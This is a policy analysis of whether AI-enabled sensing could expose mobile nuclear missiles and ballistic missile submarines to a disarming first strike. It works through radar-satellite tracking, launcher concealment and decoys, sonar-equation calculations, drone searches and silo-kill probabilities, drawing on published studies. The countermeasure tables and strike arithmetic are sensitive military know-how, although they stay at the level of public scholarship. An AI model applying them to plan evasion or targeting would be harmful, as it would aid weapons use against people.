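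Another weakness of GMTI is that it registers only movement towards or away from the satellite. A truck moving at right angles to the radar's line of sight disappears for 36 to 100 seconds, during which it travels 200 to 560 metres. This happens on almost every turn. On an empty road the radar can pick the truck up again, but at a busy junction it may start following the wrong vehicle.

The crew could also put a flat-sided box over the launcher to reflect radar waves away from the satellite. This would reduce the launcher's radar cross-section, a measure of how large an object appears to radar. Li's baseline for an uncovered launcher is 10 square metres, which would require 21 satellites. For the same coverage, the United States would need 50 satellites at 2 square metres, 200 at 0.2, and 2,139 at the theoretical limit of 0.01.

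AI could repair some of these breaks. The designers of an American radar programme in the late 1990s planned to predict a lost truck's movement along the road network and to follow every possible branch after a junction. A modern model with better knowledge of traffic and of the crew's habits would more often guess which branch the truck took. But if the system picked the right vehicle 95 percent of the time at each busy junction, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of still following the right truck after ten.

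Some of the evasion methods Li describes depend on satellites being scarce. He acknowledged that if several watched the same place, at least one might have a good view, and small satellites have made such coverage much more affordable. Trees are a more lasting problem, because the kind of radar he considered can't see through them. Stealth covers might work even better against today's small satellites than he estimated, because his figures assumed large, powerful radars.

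### The dispute over survivability

Later modelling supported a similar conclusion. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated satellite constellations, the attacker's growing uncertainty about each launcher's location, and nuclear attacks on both a peer and a weaker adversary. Tracking launchers took 50 or more radar satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system, and thought radar satellites were unlikely to seriously undermine mobile missiles.

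Lieber and Press expect the search to keep getting easier. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on their 2017 article, they say that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge" but that hiding them is harder than ever. They point to better radar satellites, drones, sensors left on the ground, and faster processing of a wider range of signals. They also expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen.

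North Korea should be one of the easier places to find and track mobile missiles. It is about 80 times smaller than China, and a launcher that disappeared an hour ago could be in only about 4 percent of North Korea's territory. But 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and expects the number to grow. An attacker that couldn't tell which launchers had nuclear warheads would have to find nearly all of them.

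The main disagreement is about how well crews hide. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other scholars implicitly assume launchers are poorly operated, and that simple changes to how crews operate could make mobile missiles survivable today, though this doesn't show that real crews have made those changes. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War succeeded more than scholars recognise, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit.

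Both claims can be true. A good model would probably find careless crews first, by detecting that they reuse the same hiding places or always move on the same night of the week. Once a government knew about the problem, it could order crews to vary their routes without building anything or stealing a model, so adaptation time would be short. An exclusive lead would then help the attacker mainly while the target didn't know that its crews' habits were revealing where its missiles were.

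### Countermeasures and what the searcher can do about them

Few countermeasures are perfect, and most have some answer.

| Countermeasure | What it does | How the searcher can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Netting and radar-absorbing covers | Distort heat signals and weaken radar echoes | Follow the truck to its hiding place, or leave sensors on the ground nearby |
| Tunnels | Hide the truck from satellites | Map the entrances in advance and block them |
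| Decoys | Multiply the number of vehicles to check | Compare several kinds of sensor, and trace each vehicle back to where it came from |
| Short moves under cloud | Defeat photography | Use radar |
| Jamming | Blinds or confuses radar | Look from several satellites, and locate the jammer by its signal |
| Attacks on satellites | Remove the sensors | Use many small satellites and launch replacements |

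Of the ways to hide a mobile launcher, tunnels involve the biggest trade-off. Satellites can't see a launcher inside a tunnel, but the tunnel doesn't move, so an attacker that knows all the entrances doesn't have to find the launcher. The defender needs more tunnels than the attacker can watch and block. It can build them, but probably not within a few months.

Moving launchers under cloud is much cheaper. Li recommended that China occasionally relocate a few launchers in peacetime, choosing cloudy weather and sheltered roads, and store the warheads separately until they were needed. This would avoid driving nuclear weapons around the country, and a missile crew could start doing it almost at once. Radar works through cloud, but the crew can use trees, buildings and turns to interrupt its tracking.

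Jamming or attacking satellites is less useful against a surprise attack, because a state that did either in peacetime would start a crisis. Large constellations also make it harder to destroy enough satellites to matter. Fetter and Sankaran describe how the owner of a large communications network could replace lost satellites by launching 60 on a single rocket. A network of small radar satellites would have some of the same resilience.

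The United States has its own reasons to study these methods. It has no truck-mounted nuclear missiles, but its Army and Marine Corps are fielding conventional mobile launchers in the Pacific. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, considers it an open question whether these launchers could survive against China and thinks disrupting Chinese reconnaissance may be crucial.

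### Launchers in garrison

Most of this difficulty disappears if the launchers are in their garrisons. A garrison is a fixed site that the attacker can identify years in advance, and the launchers inside are unprotected and close together. The attacker needs to know only whether they are there. Radar satellites can check a few dozen known sites far more easily than they can search a mountain range, and checking the garrisons doesn't require a frontier AI model.

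Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, modelled how many Chinese weapons would survive a first strike. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) applied the model to strikes by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in every case. Wu concluded that China had a very low standard for effective deterrence and had been content to leave its enemies uncertain. In a talk on the model, Wu (2019) described the outlook for the offence-defence competition between China and the United States as mixed. But he thought it "highly unlikely" that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

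*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a more recent analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applied Wu's model and detection probabilities to China's forces in 2025 and 2035. It concluded that very few mobile launchers would survive a peacetime attack unless China changed how it dispersed them. More would survive on high alert. Even so, it estimated that if American surveillance kept improving, a strike in the 2030s could leave China with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads.

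These results depend on what the launchers do after they leave. Wu's model assumes that they go to underground sites, which gives American sensors several chances to detect them and puts them in places the attacker may already know about. Launchers that followed Li's advice and kept moving between ordinary hiding places might be more likely to survive. People can also disagree about how well fewer than 30 warheads would deter an attack. CSIS describes them as a small retaliatory force that future missile defences might try to stop, but also says that this number of 425-kiloton warheads would devastate American cities.

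The strike itself would be difficult. CSIS assumes the United States would have to keep half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia. That would leave about 835 for all targets in China, fewer than the 1,060 needed for moving launchers alone, according to Li's formula.

Dispersing mobile missiles earlier would help them survive but could make a crisis worse. Bracken says that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so could provoke a rival to strike first. Fetter and Sankaran warn of a related danger: with better surveillance, an attacker could detect crews preparing to leave and might strike before they got away. Even without better tracking, AI could increase this danger by recognising signs of departure in existing images and intercepted signals earlier than a human analyst would. The warning would be most useful to an attacker that already had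 weapons a few minutes away.

### Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025

People who doubt that missile trucks can be found have often cited the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired Scud short-range ballistic missiles from mobile launchers, which American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study the US Air Force commissioned afterwards, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of the launchers.

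Long and Green objected that the Scud hunt was a poor guide to a nuclear counterforce campaign because the stakes and the available intelligence were different. CSIS considers Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran, Operation Rising Lion, a closer comparison. Israel's preparations took years and included infiltrating Iran's military and smuggling attack drones into the country. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in later ones.

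These are Israel's own figures, but even if they are right, about 240 launchers survived. Iran could also fire while Israel was hunting. A campaign that destroys a third of the launchers over several days can greatly reduce conventional missile fire, but against a nuclear force it would be a disaster for the attacker. The Iranian case shows that launchers have become easier to find since 1991, but not that anyone could find nearly all of them at once.

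Better sensors, drones and human intelligence probably explain most of why Israel did so much better than the coalition had. Control of the air doesn't explain the difference, because both attackers could fly over enemy territory. But it does limit what we can learn from either war about China or Russia. CSIS notes that aircraft and drones need control of the air to wait over an area until a launcher appears, and that the United States couldn't count on having it in a war with China. The Atlantic Council's *Left of Launch* (2017) says America's adversaries recognised that conceding the air helped Western forces find and attack targets.

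Without aircraft overhead, an attacker would depend much more on spies, intercepted signals, and satellites, which have gaps in coverage. An excellent AI model could make all of these more useful, but it couldn't keep a drone circling over China while Chinese air defences still worked.

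## Finding and tracking ballistic missile submarines

A missile submarine is about 170 metres long, more than nine times the length of China's DF-31 launch truck, but water hides it from the cameras and radars that could reveal a truck. Navies have to hunt it mainly by sound, and its crew avoids detection by going deep, moving slowly and keeping the machinery quiet. The threat from AI therefore depends on how much a better model could improve detection using the sound that existing sensors already pick up, and how much further progress would depend on sensors that nobody has built.

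### Why hunters listen

Seawater absorbs light and radio waves over short distances, while low-frequency sound can cross hundreds of kilometres of ocean. A submarine also disturbs the electric and magnetic fields around it, but Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, puts the range of electric detection at tens of metres and of magnetic detection at about one kilometre. Because the magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, a sensor would have to be about 200 times as sensitive to reach six kilometres, the range some people claim quantum magnetometers could achieve. Stefanick thinks decoys would easily fool such a sensor.

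Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. This works against quiet submarines, but they can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect them, so they have time to leave. Passive sonar only listens, which suits a hunter that wants to stay hidden.

Whether passive sonar can pick out a submarine depends on five quantities. Textbooks such as Robert Urick's *Principles of Underwater Sound* combine them in the passive sonar equation:

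signal excess = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

Each term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an extra 10 means ten times the power and an extra 3 means about double. When the signal excess is above zero, the sonar detects the submarine more often than not.

| Term | What it measures | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| SL, source level | How much noise the submarine makes | Quieter machinery, lower speed |
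| TL, transmission loss | How much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor | Distance, water temperature, depth, the seabed |
| NL, noise level | Background noise at the sensor | Shipping, wind and waves, marine animals |
| AG, array gain | The benefit of combining many underwater microphones to listen in one direction | A longer array, better ways of combining the signals |
| DT, detection threshold | How far a signal must stand out before the system reports a submarine | Better recognition software, longer listening, more tolerance for false alarms |

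Better software can't change the first three terms, though it can predict transmission loss and so suggest where to listen. It can lower the detection threshold and perhaps add some array gain, which depends mostly on the array's physical length.

### What three decibels would buy

Suppose a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, which Stefanick quotes from an early-2000s Chinese source for China's Type 094 missile submarine. The other numbers are invented: background noise of 60, an array gain of 25 and a detection threshold of 5. The sonar can then detect the submarine until transmission loss reaches 80 decibels. If sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the distance in metres, so the detection range is 10 km.

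Suppose a new model lowers the threshold by 3 decibels. Under spherical spreading, the range grows by a factor of 10^(3/20), or about 1.4, from 10 km to 14 km. In shallow water, the surface and seabed can trap the sound so that it spreads only sideways, as a widening cylinder. The loss then grows with 10 times the logarithm of distance, so the same 3 decibels multiply the range by 10^(3/10), or about 2. If the spreading became cylindrical beyond 10 km, the new range would be 20 km. A fixed sensor would cover twice the area in the first case and four times the area in the second.

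A moving hunter gains less from a longer detection range, because it sweeps a strip whose width grows only in proportion to the range. Stefanick calculates how long such a search would take. He assumes that ten American attack submarines (nuclear-powered boats that hunt ships and other submarines) look for five SSBNs in 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area he assigns to either Russia's or China's patrol waters. Each hunter moves at 10 km/h, detects everything within 10 km and never raises a false alarm. Each SSBN stays in its own fifth of the area, and the Americans know the boundaries.

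If the SSBNs sat still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, they can wander into water that the hunters have already checked, and the probability of having found any one of them after t days is roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

The chance of having found any given boat reaches 95 percent after about 180 days, and the chance of having found all five by then is only 77 percent. The table adds the 3-decibel gain to Stefanick's case.

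| Case | Detection range | Time to a 95% chance of finding each boat | Chance of finding all five within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefanick's assumptions | 10 km | about 180 days | about 10% |
| 3 dB better, spherical spreading | 14 km | about 130 days | about 23% |
| 3 dB better, cylindrical spreading | 20 km | about 90 days | about 45% |

That is a large improvement for a navy fighting a long conventional war, but it is far from enough for a disarming strike, which requires knowing every boat's position at the same moment. To have a 95 percent chance of finding each boat within a week, the hunters would need about 27 times the original range. That would take a gain of 29 decibels under spherical spreading or 14 under cylindrical spreading. These figures are for undefended SSBNs.

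### Noise, false alarms and quieter boats

Background noise and transmission loss in the ocean vary by much more than 3 decibels. Stefanick reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. Off Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can alter transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Noise in the Barents Sea, one of Russia's patrol areas, has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping increases, which would cancel a 3-decibel gain in three years. In simulations of warmer seas, *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that detection ranges would shrink in most of the areas it examined.

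The target can also make less noise, most easily by slowing down. Chinese naval researchers estimated that an American towed array in the Miyako Strait, between two Japanese islands, could pick up the distinctive tones of a fast submarine 4 to 49 km away, but those of a slow one only 1 to 6 km away. SSBNs already patrol slowly, so they would gain less by slowing down further. Quieter machinery also helps, but once the sea's background noise masks the boat, further quieting brings little benefit. Stefanick thinks passive detection ranges have been shrinking for all submarines, despite better signal processing.

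Better software is most likely to help by reducing false alarms. A sonar system searching a large area makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. At a million an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms every hour. Operators could set the system to report only stronger signals, but then it would miss submarines with faint signals. A model that recognised whales, fishing boats and pumps more reliably would let operators lower the detection threshold, so that the system reported weaker signals without raising more false alarms.

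False alarms are a bigger problem when the attacker is trying to track submarines over time. Tracking software links separate detections into a likely path, and false detections can form paths as convincing as real ones. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. The remedy is better or more frequent sensor data, which more AI chips wouldn't provide.

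Two recent studies conclude that AI will help find submarines only gradually. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*), examined the technologies most often said to threaten submarines' concealment, which according to a summary of the article were quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, called that improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", and thought it highly unlikely that a threat to SSBNs would emerge in the coming decades. The sonar equation makes the finding about passive sonar plausible, because AI works on a signal that already travels a long way, while the other sensors must first get a usable signal through the water. The summary applies the conclusion about SSBNs only to forces that are survivable today, so it may not hold for a fleet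 of noisy boats.

Stefanick reviewed how neural networks had performed on sonar tasks and found that they did best when combined with ocean physics and older signal-processing methods. With enough training data they could beat conventional classifiers, but their performance still fell when the signal was weak compared with the noise, as it normally is when hunting an SSBN. He found no thorough study of whether they keep working when the season or location changes. AI has improved a lot since he wrote this, but Sanchez reached a similar conclusion in the summer of 2026.

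A navy's secret submarine recordings could be as important as its AI model for finding submarines. The United States has been recording other countries' submarines for decades, and a frontier model might find patterns in those recordings that analysts have missed. A rival that stole the model wouldn't get the recordings, though it could test the model on its own submarines.

### Looking for submarines from above

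Some of the boldest claims involve satellites, which can cross any ocean without permission. The table compares them with magnetic sensors and underwater drones.

| Method | Depth | Weather | Coverage | Continuous tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites looking for wakes | Weak against deep, slow boats | Radar works through cloud, but strong wind hides wakes | Most ocean areas every few hours | The boat moves between passes |
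| Laser ranging from satellites | A few hundred metres at best | Cloud blocks it | A narrow strip under each beam | Any cloud breaks the track |
| Magnetic sensors on aircraft | About 1 km from sensor to boat | Little effect | A small area around the aircraft | Only while the aircraft stays close |
| Underwater drones | Can dive towards the boat | Little effect | A few kilometres around each drone | Until the battery or fuel runs out |

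A submarine leaves turbulence and underwater waves behind it, and these can reach the surface and slightly change how it reflects radar. The United States and the Soviet Union both studied this effect extensively from the 1970s. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites, radar could identify the wake in the right conditions, but was much less likely to do so if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite could combine a high chance of detecting an SSBN on patrol with a low rate of false alarms.

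Even a successful detection would go out of date quickly. If a satellite spotted a submarine moving at 10 km/h and no other satellite passed for three hours, the submarine could by then be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The next satellite would have to find the wake again and distinguish it from the wakes of passing ships.

Lasers can search deeper than radar because blue-green light penetrates seawater better. The *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer* reports that a US Navy programme has reached 200 metres, and press reports of a Chinese satellite project have mentioned 500 metres. But submarines can dive below 200 metres, and clouds can block the light. Over the Taiwan Strait, for example, clouds cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the sky.

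Covering enough ocean is harder still. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 km a second, so Stefanick calculates that its laser would have to fire about 2,000 times a second to hit a ten-metre-wide hull three times. At one joule per pulse, roughly the minimum in one published model, this would take a two-kilowatt laser. If scanning strips 100 metres apart were enough to detect a 170-metre hull, one beam would need about 165 days to cover 10 million square kilometres once, even with no cloud and no time lost over land. Checking the same area every hour would take about 4,000 beams. AI could help process the reflections, but clouds would still block the laser.

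### Following a submarine with drones

Underwater drones could get much closer to submarines, and the most serious proposals for tracking submarines rely on them. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* describes SHARK, a drone developed for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to find and follow stealthy submarines with active sonar. The submarine's crew would hear the sonar, so the tracking would not stay secret. An attacker might accept that if the submarine couldn't escape the drone.

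A quiet drone using passive sonar would have to match the submarine's speed and endurance. Chinese researchers estimated that a large American drone fitted with a hydrogen-oxygen power source could travel about 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h. It would run out of fuel in about 12 days, while an SSBN can stay at sea for months. At 19 km/h it would last little more than a day. Diesel engines would extend the range but make the drone much noisier. A nuclear drone quiet enough for the job would approach the cost of an attack submarine.

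Instead, a fleet of drones could pass the submarine from one to the next. The submarine's route would be unknown, so a replacement would have to be within reach wherever the first drone stopped following. Stefanick assumes that the drones can signal to each other over 10 km, which he considers generous for a covert signal. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would then take about 100,000 drones, plus others in transit or under repair. Longer-lasting batteries wouldn't reduce this number, because it depends on the drones' communication range. Better autonomy wouldn't reduce it much either.

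Drone ships avoid some of these problems because they can carry more fuel and communicate with satellites. An article from City St George's, University of London, describes a scenario in which hundreds of them share data while AI combines faint clues and predicts where a submarine will go. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that nuclear planners should take such vessels into account. But if 500 drone ships spread out over 10 million square kilometres, each would have to watch 20,000 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 80 km. With a detection range of 10 km, a ship would cover less than 2 percent of its share at any moment. AI could improve the search by sending ships to the most promising places, but it would first need some evidence of where those places were.

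### The prediction that the oceans will become transparent

The best-known study on the other side, *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge et al., Australian National University, 2020), concluded that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. It describes a hypothetical dense network that combines all of these sensors on satellites, aircraft, ships, drones and the seabed. The network would look for sound, magnetic changes, wakes, heat, chemical and biological traces, and particles from the submarine's reactor, and compare the readings with a detailed computer model of the ocean.

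The strongest reason to take this threat seriously is that several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose two independent sensors each detect a submarine half the time and give a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. If the system reports a submarine only when both respond, false alarms fall to one in a million, but it catches the submarine only a quarter of the time. With more sensors and repeated checks, it could recover many of the missed detections. Stefanick agrees that independent sensors improve tracking, and says the United States should keep looking for combinations that might expose its own submarines. The method fails if slow, deep submarines produce almost no signal for most of the sensors to detect.

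Bradbury and colleagues didn't calculate whether they do. Experts at a workshop listed developments that might matter, such as better batteries and underwater communication, and estimated how likely each was to bring about the next. Software then combined their estimates with evidence from published papers, including work on detecting reactors by their antineutrinos and finding sharks from DNA in the water. The study initially assumed that a successful sensor network would have a 90 percent chance of making the oceans transparent, and that successful counter-detection technology would have a 75 percent chance of preventing it. Such figures depended largely on whether a field had recently made rapid or steady progress.

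Bradbury and colleagues found that progress in hiding submarines would lower the chance of a transparent ocean only from "very likely" to "likely", but this follows fairly directly from their assumption that hiding would be less effective than sensing. They also defined a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect large unusual objects, while an attacker has to identify each SSBN and keep track of it.

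The two sides disagree less about the next few years than the titles of their papers suggest. Stefanick expects SSBNs to remain survivable for the next 20 years "and beyond", while the Australian study's forecast is for the 2050s. The Hoover Institution thinks new undersea drones and sensors might transform submarine operations, particularly in the late 2030s and 2040s, but that all of them face substantial development problems. A sudden advance in AI could bring those dates forward by speeding up research and design, but people would still have to build and deploy the sensor network.

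### Open ocean and defended seas

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), "undersea geography is destiny", at least to some degree. American SSBNs have tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific to hide in, and they usually patrol without escorts. Ten hunters like those in Stefanick's example, searching an area ten times larger, would need about five years to reach a 95 percent chance of finding each boat. This assumes that each hunter could detect an American SSBN at 10 km, which is optimistic because these are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world.

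Russian and Chinese boats don't have that freedom. Their bases are close to American allies, and attack submarines could detect the boats as they leave. Since Finland joined NATO, Russia's northern submarine bases have been within 200 km of alliance territory. Both countries therefore keep their SSBNs in seas near home, called bastions, where aircraft, warships, minefields and seabed sensors can protect them. Russia's bastions are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea.

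A smaller area is easier to search, but the hunter is also in danger there. The defenders can use active sonar freely, because they don't need to hide. They can place silent receivers away from the transmitter, so the hunter doesn't know where the receivers are. If, on any given day, their sensors are three times as likely to find the hunter as the hunter is to find the SSBN, they will find the hunter first in three cases out of four. An SSBN can also deliberately lead a pursuer past friendly sensors, which Cold War analysts called delousing.

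Decoys slow the search further. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone with a range of 1,400 km that can imitate a submarine. Nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works, but a simple decoy needs little more than a loudspeaker and a recording of a submarine.

AI may favour a country that is protecting its ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) near its own coast. The defender's sensors stay in the same places, so its AI can learn the normal background noise. The defender also knows when its own submarines pass, which gives it correctly labelled training examples. The attacker gets brief recordings from unfamiliar positions. Graham and Singer, in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer Chinese network running from the seabed to space. Near China, this network could endanger the American attack submarines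 that would hunt Chinese SSBNs, but it would be much less dangerous to an American SSBN in the middle of the Pacific.

Hunting in both countries' bastions, with ten attack submarines for each country, would also take 20 of the roughly 50 that the United States had in 2022. In a war over Taiwan, the navy would want the same boats to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

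Geography once gave submarine hunters a strong advantage. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to leave their northern bases and sail through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities. According to Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the United States exploited this with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed.

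SOSUS relied on the way sound travels in the deep ocean. Sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. It bends towards the layer where it travels slowest, so it stays there and can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS couldn't pinpoint a submarine, but it could locate one well enough for the navy to send aircraft and attack submarines. An attack submarine could then follow a Soviet boat quietly, sometimes for its whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the boat again.

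In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American submarines trailed Soviet ones so successfully that some called the period the American submarine force's "happy time". American boats followed so closely that they collided with their targets at least three times in 1970. The United States had this advantage because Soviet submarines were loud and had to take a particular route, and because it already had sensors and crews in place.

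The Soviet Union escaped SOSUS tracking mainly by changing its missiles. The Delta class, which entered service in the 1970s, carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters close to home. The submarines no longer had to pass the listening posts and could be guarded by Soviet warships, and the shallower water disrupted the deep-water sound transmission that SOSUS depended on.

The Soviet navy also obtained technology for making its submarines quieter. *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, says the US Navy responded in the 1980s by sending attack submarines into the bastions. This kept the best Soviet attack submarines at home guarding the SSBNs. But CSBA considers the approach unsustainable, because with dozens of quiet boats the Soviet Union could have protected its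 SSBNs and still overwhelmed American forces elsewhere.

The Americans still had ways to track the Deltas. Long and Green describe ships towing long microphone arrays near the bastions, temporary listening networks, and taps on Soviet naval cables, which revealed patrol tactics and timing. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and "do a body count". This is one commander's recollection, and the ability was never tested in a war. Soviet leaders seem to have taken the threat seriously, partly because they had a spy ring inside the US Navy.

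Cote, a historian of submarine warfare, has also argued that the US Navy kept its lead by trying to work out how to hunt its own submarines (Defense One, 2020). A country that leads in AI could likewise use its model to find weaknesses in its own fleet before a rival did. Cote (2019) notes that fears, or hopes, of transparent oceans have come and gone before, and calls the present ones unfounded from an American perspective.

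### Where a sudden gain would matter most

Cold War experience suggests that a new AI model would help soonest with intelligence about where submarines start their patrols. Satellites can already see boats in port and on the surface. A model that combined those images with intercepted messages and maintenance schedules might predict when an SSBN would leave, so that an attack submarine could wait for it. This would use existing equipment, and the targeted country might not notice for months.

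The attack submarine would still have to keep up with its target. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so a hunter has to manoeuvre around the target to locate it. Stefanick says this becomes unreliable in long, secret pursuits if the hunter is neither quieter nor faster than its target. He thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the acoustic advantage it had over the Soviet navy. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that Chinese missile submarines weren't loud enough for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began, and that it had to follow them from the start of each patrol.

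China would be the most tempting target for this approach because it has only six SSBNs. If just one were at sea in peacetime, ten hunters searching 3 million square kilometres would have about a 62 percent chance of finding it within 60 days. A 3-decibel gain would raise that to 74 or 85 percent, depending on how the sound spread. Following the submarine from port could be much quicker than searching for it. China could respond by sending more boats out, checking behind each one for pursuers and keeping them in noisier water. It could do much of this with its existing ships and crews, but only after it realised that someone was listening more closely.

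## Destroying what is found and intercepting what survives

Finding a missile helps an attacker only if they can destroy it before launch. The hard part with missile trucks and submarines is finding them. Silos used to be hard to destroy, because most Cold War warheads landed too far away to break them open.

### Accuracy and silos

Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends on two distances. The lethal radius is how close the warhead has to explode. The aiming error, which engineers call circular error probable, is the radius of the circle around the target in which half of the warheads land. A standard textbook formula combines them:

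chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ aiming error)²)

| Lethal radius ÷ aiming error | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 79% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 99.8% |

An attacker can raise the ratio of lethal radius to aiming error with a more powerful warhead or a more accurate one. Accuracy helps much more, because the lethal radius grows only with about the cube root of explosive power. Doubling the ratio takes either a warhead about eight times as powerful or half the aiming error.

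In their brief for the Belfer Center, Lieber and Press estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about 90 percent today. They attribute the improvement to better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position. If inaccuracy were the only cause of failure, these estimates would imply that the ratio in the table rose from about 0.37 to about 1.8. They conclude that a strike could plausibly destroy even an arsenal of 200 hardened silos.

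Accuracy has probably improved more than that. Ludvik (2017), reviewing the academic article behind the brief in *Article Review 88*, explains that in Lieber and Press's analysis modern warheads no longer miss and fail only when they malfunction. If so, better guidance, from AI or anything else, would hardly improve on 90 percent, and the attacker would have to send a second warhead instead.

Sending a second warhead at the same silo used to be a problem because the first one's explosion could destroy or deflect it, an effect called "fratricide". If the first warhead exploded too far away, it could leave the silo intact and still ruin the second attempt. With accurate warheads, the first one either destroys the silo or fails to explode, leaving the way clear for the second.

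Greater accuracy also means an attack would kill fewer bystanders. A more accurate warhead can be less powerful, and an attacker can set it to explode high enough to avoid most of the fallout while still destroying the silo. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that some strikes would create virtually no radioactive fallout. Pimpale thinks further improvements in guidance could cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He adds that this wouldn't make a disarming strike technically easier, but would make leaders more willing to consider one.

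Critics have asked whether an attacker would need nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press reply that America's most powerful conventional bomb, the GBU-57, has the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon. A conventional weapon has to hit a silo directly, and bad weather or jamming could spoil its aim. Ludvik takes the conventional threat more seriously and notes that governments considering preventive strikes in past crises tended to prefer conventional weapons. Lieber and Press seem to have the better argument about disarming strikes, because one missed silo could be a disaster.

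Ludvik mainly criticizes what Lieber and Press say about finding targets, and he doesn't dispute what they say about accuracy. They had to rely on Cold War data for submarines, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their results for North Korea's mobile launchers don't carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Pimpale is generally sympathetic but says their 2006 model of an American strike on Russia made several optimistic assumptions. Lieber and Press concede that, given enough time and motivation, many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy.

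If they are right about accuracy, silos became vulnerable well before frontier AI, and a better AI model would add little to the threat. Silos are still protected by their number and by the option of launching their missiles before the incoming warheads arrive.

### The arithmetic of total success

Suppose an attacker has 100 targets and a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independent of the others. On average, one target will survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each target.

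The table extends the calculation to China's 343 silos for intercontinental missiles.

| Chance of destroying each target | Missing none of 100 | Missing none of 343 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 37% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 71% |
| 99.95% | 95% | 84% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% |

An attacker could try to move down the table by sending more warheads. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo and they fail independently, sending two raises the chance to 99 percent and sending three raises it to 99.9 percent. But sending three to each Chinese silo would take 1,029 warheads, more than the 835 that CSIS assumes the United States could spare for all targets in China. Even then, the attacker would have a 29 percent chance of missing at least one silo. That silo might be empty, but the attacker couldn't count on it.

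Extra warheads also help much less when they fail for the same reason. Suppose each warhead has a 10 percent chance of failing, and half of that chance comes from something that would defeat any warhead sent to that silo, such as a lid stronger than the attacker's intelligence suggests. A second warhead then raises the chance of success from 90 to about 95 percent, instead of the 99 percent it would reach if the failures were independent, and further warheads could not raise it above 95.

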